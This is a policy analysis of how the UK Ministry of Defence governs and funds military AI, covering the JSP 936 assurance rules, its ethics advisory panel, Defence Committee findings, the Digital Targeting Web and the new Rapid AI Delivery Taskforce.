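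Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had described this danger to the MOD's ethics advisers almost three months earlier. According to the MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), he argued that a false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so users need to be able to challenge, correct or ignore outputs. Doing so takes time, which faster targeting is meant to save. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, recommended that armed forces keep strong legal and ethical safeguards as automation speeds up their decisions.

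### The MOD's assessment of itself

Seventeen defence organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, have each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The RAISO makes sure the organisation has the right rules, training and ways to report a problem, but does not test or certify systems. Each year, the organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

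In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence published a summary of these statements. It described implementation as "at a formative stage" and named the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge. Some technical experts were supporting their RAISO on top of their main jobs. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Officials also reported inconsistent contract terms and said they still had work to do turning general policy into advice for particular uses.

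This is the MOD's assessment of itself, based on information from its own organisations. It is frank about staffing, which makes it more credible than a list of successes would be. But it gives no figures to support its conclusion that governance matches the level of AI activity. The summary does not show how many systems teams had placed at each risk rating, or how many they had rejected or withdrawn. Those numbers would be better evidence that the process can stop a bad project.

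### Criticism from outside

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) and found eight areas of practical difficulty, including whether a team's evidence and argument are adequate. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* also lists the management of evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethical considerations. Cockburn and Farrow regard the rules as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. They analysed the text of the rules rather than a sample of projects, so their work shows where teams are likely to struggle but not how often.

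When the Ministry of Defence issued its AI rules, JSP 936, it acknowledged in a covering note that they were in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

A freedom-of-information request showed that the MOD does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported this in November and added that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This matches the MOD's published position on low-risk office tools, which makes users responsible for checking the output. However, JSP 936 also requires documents made with AI to say so clearly, at least where the tool falls within its scope. The MOD included such a statement for the foreword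 of JSP 936 itself. Without a central record, it cannot easily tell how often staff leave the statement out.

Action on Armed Violence, a London charity that studies the harm done by explosive weapons, has made a broader criticism. In October, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The MOD's answer on contractors, which Pollard gave a year earlier, is that their systems must meet its own standards. On secrecy, it can point to the fact that it has published JSP 936, the RAISO summary and some minutes of its ethics panel. But it has not made its guidance on scoring ethical risk generally available, so outsiders cannot check a rating.

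In a further article that November, *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticised the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. JSP 936 requires staff to monitor how AI performs in use, but a force that does not record the civilians it kills cannot measure how often its targeting software contributes to a mistake.

### Advice on ethics and new plans for testing

The MOD has also sought criticism from invited experts. It dates its AI Ethics Advisory Panel to 2021, although its own *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020) had already set out the panel's remit. The panel, chaired by the permanent secretary, was to offer advice, scrutiny and challenge, but had no power to take decisions. Drone Wars' *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) noted that the 2022 policy called the panel "an informal advisory board" and omitted its terms of reference.

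The AI Ethics Advisory Panel included both insiders and possible critics. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) included two lieutenant generals and two directors general, with DAIC representatives among the supporting officials. Those present in December 2025 included Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at Portsmouth, Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons.

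The panel's clearest influence was on policy. The Ministry of Defence describes the panel as "instrumental" in developing the five principles, and says it advised on the 2022 strategy and reviewed draft policy and real cases. The panel had no power to stop or change a particular system, and there is no public example of it doing so.

At the December meeting, which came ten months after the previous one, members asked to meet more often. According to the Ministry of Defence's record, they advised it to consider the ethical risks of not using AI as well as those of using it. They also wanted operators to have established ways to disagree with a machine. Several small uses of AI can shape a targeting decision before anyone makes it, so they suggested that the forces track where AI has informed earlier steps and who checked it.

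The MOD has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, announced in June 2026. Drone Wars took this to mean that the MOD preferred experts to ethics, but the new name is weak evidence for that, since the old panel was also made up of experts. It matters more whether the new group includes people as sceptical as Moyes, and whether the MOD publishes the group's advice.

Defence leaders set out further plans that month in a Ministry of Defence (MOD) open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI. They also said that the MOD would work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, to explore ways to rapidly evaluate any supplier's model for any task. This could ease the shortage of qualified staff, because each organisation would have less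 testing to do alone. The MOD would still need to test the whole system with its users, who may trust a good model too much. The leaders gave no date for the new evaluations, but they aimed to make the most advanced models available "as soon as possible" at every security classification. Staff may therefore have the models before the MOD can test them quickly.

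## Who runs military AI in Britain after the 2025 defence reforms?

No single person or body runs military AI in Britain. The DAIC now belongs to the National Armaments Director Group (NAD Group), the MOD's procurement, science and digital arm. A newer team, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID), reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces. The services still buy AI for themselves. In January 2025, shortly before the reforms began, MPs had warned about scattered responsibility.

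### What the Defence Committee found

The Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) draws on 22 written submissions and three hearings in early 2024. A sub-committee in the previous Parliament gathered this evidence, and the new committee finished the report after the general election interrupted the work. Many of the witnesses came from companies that sell AI to armed forces, such as Palantir, Anduril and Faculty, and stood to gain if the MOD bought more of it. But academics and a retired air marshal described much the same problems, and the minister for procurement at the time conceded that he "would like to go a lot further". The committee left the ethics of AI weapons to the Lords inquiry of 2023.

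Its central finding was a "say-do gap". Ministers and commanders spoke of AI as a technology that would transform war, while the department treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". Witnesses knew of few applications that had got beyond small experiments. Keith Dear argued in written evidence that without funded contracts and clear specifications, companies had more reason to polish their sales pitches than to build working products. The 2022 strategy had required every part of defence, within six months, to produce its own AI plan or give AI a prominent place in its other plans. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy had written a roadmap but not released it.

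Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told MPs that a drone has only a few weeks on the battlefield before the enemy learns to defeat it. The MOD was used to writing long specifications and waiting years for equipment. Parts of the strategy had also become outdated quickly. According to Palantir, other armed forces and private companies were already using several capabilities that the MOD had classed as "AI Next".

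The committee found that the MOD's digital infrastructure was late. The strategy had promised cloud computing for data classified as Secret by the end of 2022, but the MOD missed that date. Its second permanent secretary told MPs that a Secret cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but did not say how it would help AI developers. The wider Digital Backbone was also behind schedule.

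Data problems were harder to solve. Contractors or allies hold some of the most useful data, and labelling sensitive images to train AI is slow and expensive because the people who do it need security clearance. Faculty said that clearing its staff had become easier, but getting a small company's computers certified to hold even moderately sensitive data was still a "key blocker".

On skills, the second permanent secretary said that a new pay framework could add up to £18,000 a year to some civil servants' salaries. About 40 senior leaders had joined a digital training programme, which at the time included only one session on AI. According to RAND Europe, technical knowledge was concentrated in the DAIC and Dstl, but officials in the front-line commands held the power to buy.

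The Defence Committee welcomed the DAIC but doubted its influence. The Centre's head was a one-star officer, three ranks below the chiefs of the services, and industry witnesses did not know where it was based or whether it had an office. The committee wanted it to have its own premises and to arrange placements with industry so that officers could take what they learned back to their own service.

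Witnesses disagreed about who should lead. The engineering firms KBR and Frazer-Nash wanted a senior, named official to make defence AI coherent. Stringer thought someone responsible only for AI would produce "a lot of conferences" and preferred the Chief of the Defence Staff. The committee largely agreed with Stringer. It recommended that the Chief lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI, and that Strategic Command make sure the services' systems worked together.

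Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour member of the committee, presented the findings to MPs on 13 January, according to Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) followed on 4 April. By then ministers had begun to reorganise the department, and their decisions over the next year met some of the committee's requests and went against others.

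### The Strategic Defence Review and the Digital Targeting Web

The committee had seen the Strategic Defence Review, which the new government began in July 2024, as the best chance to close the gap. AI was central to the finished review, published on 2 June 2025, although the terms of reference had not mentioned it by name. The outside reviewers, led by the former NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, called for conventional forces to make much more use of AI and autonomy as an immediate priority, and for the services to share one digital foundation. The government accepted all their recommendations.

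The most ambitious project to come out of this is the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to let any suitable sensor pass information to any suitable weapon, whichever service owns them. By contrast, a warship's radar has traditionally served mainly the ship's own weapons.

For example, a drone might film what looks like a missile launcher. Software compares the footage with satellite images and intercepted radio signals to check whether they show the same object. A commander sees the result and the weapons that could reach the launcher in time, then decides whether to attack. The network sends the order and the location to a jet, an artillery battery or a cyber team, and another sensor checks what happened. AI can help match the data and rank the options. The advantage of a web over a fixed chain is that a different sensor can take over if the enemy shoots down the drone. However, the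 same connections could also send one false identification to many weapons at once.

The MOD planned to deliver the Web in 2027, with a minimum version in 2026, and ministers promised more than £1 billion for it. The MOD did not report on the Web's progress when it launched TF RAID in June 2026, or when it announced new AI contracts that November and December. This does not prove a delay. But the Web depends on sharing data between organisations, and in an open letter in June 2026 the MOD was still promising to "accelerate work" on a shared data network covering every classification. At least one thing the Web needed was therefore unfinished halfway through the year in which the minimum version was due.

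A smaller version of the idea is further along. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) announced a multi-million-pound deal between the Royal Navy and Arondite, a British software company. Arondite's Cobalt software will connect all the sensors, uncrewed vehicles and data feeds of UK Commando Force, the Royal Marines' main fighting formation. The MOD did not describe this as part of the Web, and connecting one force is much easier than connecting three services. Still, the project will give the MOD some early experience of feeding data from many sensors into a single system.

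### Where the Centre went

The 2025 reforms gave the MOD four senior leaders under the defence secretary. The permanent secretary runs the policy department, the Chief of the Defence Staff commands the heads of the services, the National Armaments Director equips the forces, and a separate chief oversees nuclear work.

These changes moved all three organisations that had founded the DAIC. Defence Digital moved from Strategic Command to the NAD Group, which also took in Dstl. The innovation team at Defence Equipment and Support became part of UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), the group's new body for bringing new technology into service. The DAIC also moved into the group, so it comes under the National Armaments Director, Rupert Pearce.

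The move has a clear benefit, since one leader can now settle disputes between the Centre's parent organisations. But it gave the Centre no authority over the services, which answer to the Chief of the Defence Staff. It also took the MOD's digital organisation away from the command that MPs had wanted to be responsible for keeping defence AI coherent.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre's official page is out of date. It still lists Defence Digital as part of Strategic Command, and it does not name the official the Centre's head reports to. Outsiders can tell which group the Centre belongs to, but not how many layers of management separate it from Pearce. This matters because MPs had taken the head's modest rank as a sign of limited influence.

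Even the Centre's name is uncertain. In *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, a government web page from 2026, the MOD calls it the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre" but keeps the abbreviation DAIC. The Centre's own page has the original name. The longer name combines those of the Centre and the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), so readers might think the two have merged.

No known announcement confirms a merger of the DAU and the Centre, or a change of name. The Centre's page is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because it is out of date in other ways. The DAU's absence from the taskforce's list of related organisations is equally weak evidence of a merger, since the taskforce works mainly with bodies that build, test or use technology. The Ministry of Defence set up the DAU to handle policy and the Centre to handle technical work, and without firmer evidence it is safest to treat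 them as separate. A merger would be significant because it would end that division between policy and delivery.

### A taskforce for urgent problems

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched TF RAID in June 2026 to get AI into the hands of the armed forces faster. Military and technical experts lead it. In their June letter the heads of the Ministry of Defence gave it four problems to work on first:

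- combining intelligence from many sources quickly, to support commanders' decisions and predict events;
- understanding radio, radar and other signals in real time, in places where an enemy is disrupting them;
- automating parts of military planning, so that staff can produce and change plans faster;
- using swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

The Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, said he was determined that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing". The MOD says it will judge the taskforce by the operational advantage it delivers rather than the technology it demonstrates. This is a sensible standard after years of pilots that produced no lasting results. Outsiders will find it hard to apply, however, because the best evidence of an advantage in war is usually secret.

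| | DAIC | TF RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the MOD | Within the NAD Group | Reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff |
| Main job | Helps all of defence adopt AI, through guidance, shared services and testing | Solves a few urgent military problems |
| Range | From office software to the front line | Military operations |
| Budget | No figure on its official page | £100 million |
| Spending rules | No published exemption | Exempt from standard financial and procedural controls |

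The two jobs overlap, since much of the taskforce's work is the strategic, cross-service kind that the DAIC was meant to run. Setting up a separate team suggests that the MOD's leaders did not expect the existing organisations to move fast enough on the problems they cared about most. The two organisations can still work well together, as in the autumn competition for drone-swarm software, where TF RAID supplied the military problem and the DAIC's Model Arena supplied the tests.

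The taskforce also partly meets what MPs had asked for. The Chief of the Defence Staff now has a team that can deliver AI, and has the authority, which the DAIC lacked, to tell the service chiefs to use what the team produces. However, the Chief shares control of AI. Five people signed the June letter, including Pearce and the permanent secretary, and each controls something the taskforce will need.

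### Faster buying and the rules on safety

The case for special treatment rests on complaints companies have made for years. Witnesses told the Defence Committee that the MOD was "very difficult" to work with, and Simona Soare of Lancaster University said it often moved too slowly for start-ups, which need regular work or cash to survive. Very few of the small companies that won grants from the MOD's innovation fund had gone on to sell at a larger scale. In the week the taskforce began, Saran's *AI Summit London* (2026) also contrasted the speed of AI with that of military innovation.

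The taskforce's exemptions could shorten the wait for approval and money, but they will help less if a company's staff are waiting for security clearance or the MOD has not certified its computers. Companies can submit ideas online through the taskforce's "Industry Front Door", but they cannot win a contract that way. In *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* the MOD makes no commitment to buy anything and warns that it may not reply to everyone, so the route offers little to a start-up with only a few months' cash left.

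In its launch announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the MOD said that the taskforce would work within "strict policies and assurance processes", as all defence AI must. The exemptions are compatible with this if they cover only matters such as business cases and spending limits, but the MOD did not list the controls that it had lifted. Under JSP 936, the committee that approves investments may also be the body that accepts a major ethical risk. If the taskforce can spend without going to that committee, someone else at the same level has to examine the risk. The MOD did not say in the announcement who that would be.

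### How much money is there?

The £100 million for TF RAID comes from the Defence Investment Plan, which sets out the Ministry of Defence's future spending. The plan also gives UK Commando Force a separate £100 million for its capabilities in general, especially in the far north of Europe. The ministry mentioned this second sum when it announced the Arondite deal, but the money is not part of the taskforce's budget or reserved for AI.

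A third sum, £3.1 million, comes from a £180 million programme for British AI companies that serves the whole public sector. The Cabinet Office announced the contract on 2 December 2026. Under it, Arondite will make it possible to swap AI models from different suppliers in and out of defence systems without replacing the underlying software, which should make the MOD less dependent on any one supplier. The work is part of an effort that TF RAID leads.

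These figures cannot be added up to give a total for military AI, because some cover much more than AI and others may cover parts of the same projects. The £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web could overlap with several of them.

The Arondite deals also show how much still depends on the services' own choices. The Navy bought Cobalt for its commandos, and the Army's 16 Air Assault Brigade uses it too. Services that choose the same software gain some of the compatibility that MPs wanted without anyone ordering it, but these two could just as easily have chosen different products.

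### A new strategy, promised in June

In the June letter, the leaders of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) told everyone in defence that AI was no longer a concern only for specialists. They promised to include AI in every major exercise and to add suitable AI goals to the objectives managers set for civil servants. They would keep a running assessment of rivals' military AI and work with the US government to get access to the most advanced American models. They also wanted a quicker way to buy AI that would not tie the MOD to one supplier.

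Few of these promises came with a date. One exception was the aim to encourage all personnel to use AI and take existing training courses within a year. Witnesses had told the Defence Committee that the 2022 strategy had the right priorities but lacked targets for measuring progress, and the same is true of most of the letter.

The detail is supposed to come in a "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", after which each part of defence will write its own plan. The 2022 strategy used the same method, with poor results. The MOD set no publication date for the new document and did not mention it when announcing the AI contracts in November and December, so it is unclear whether the document has appeared. John Healey, one of its main sponsors, signed the letter as defence secretary but had become chancellor by December, and Wes Streeting had taken over at defence.
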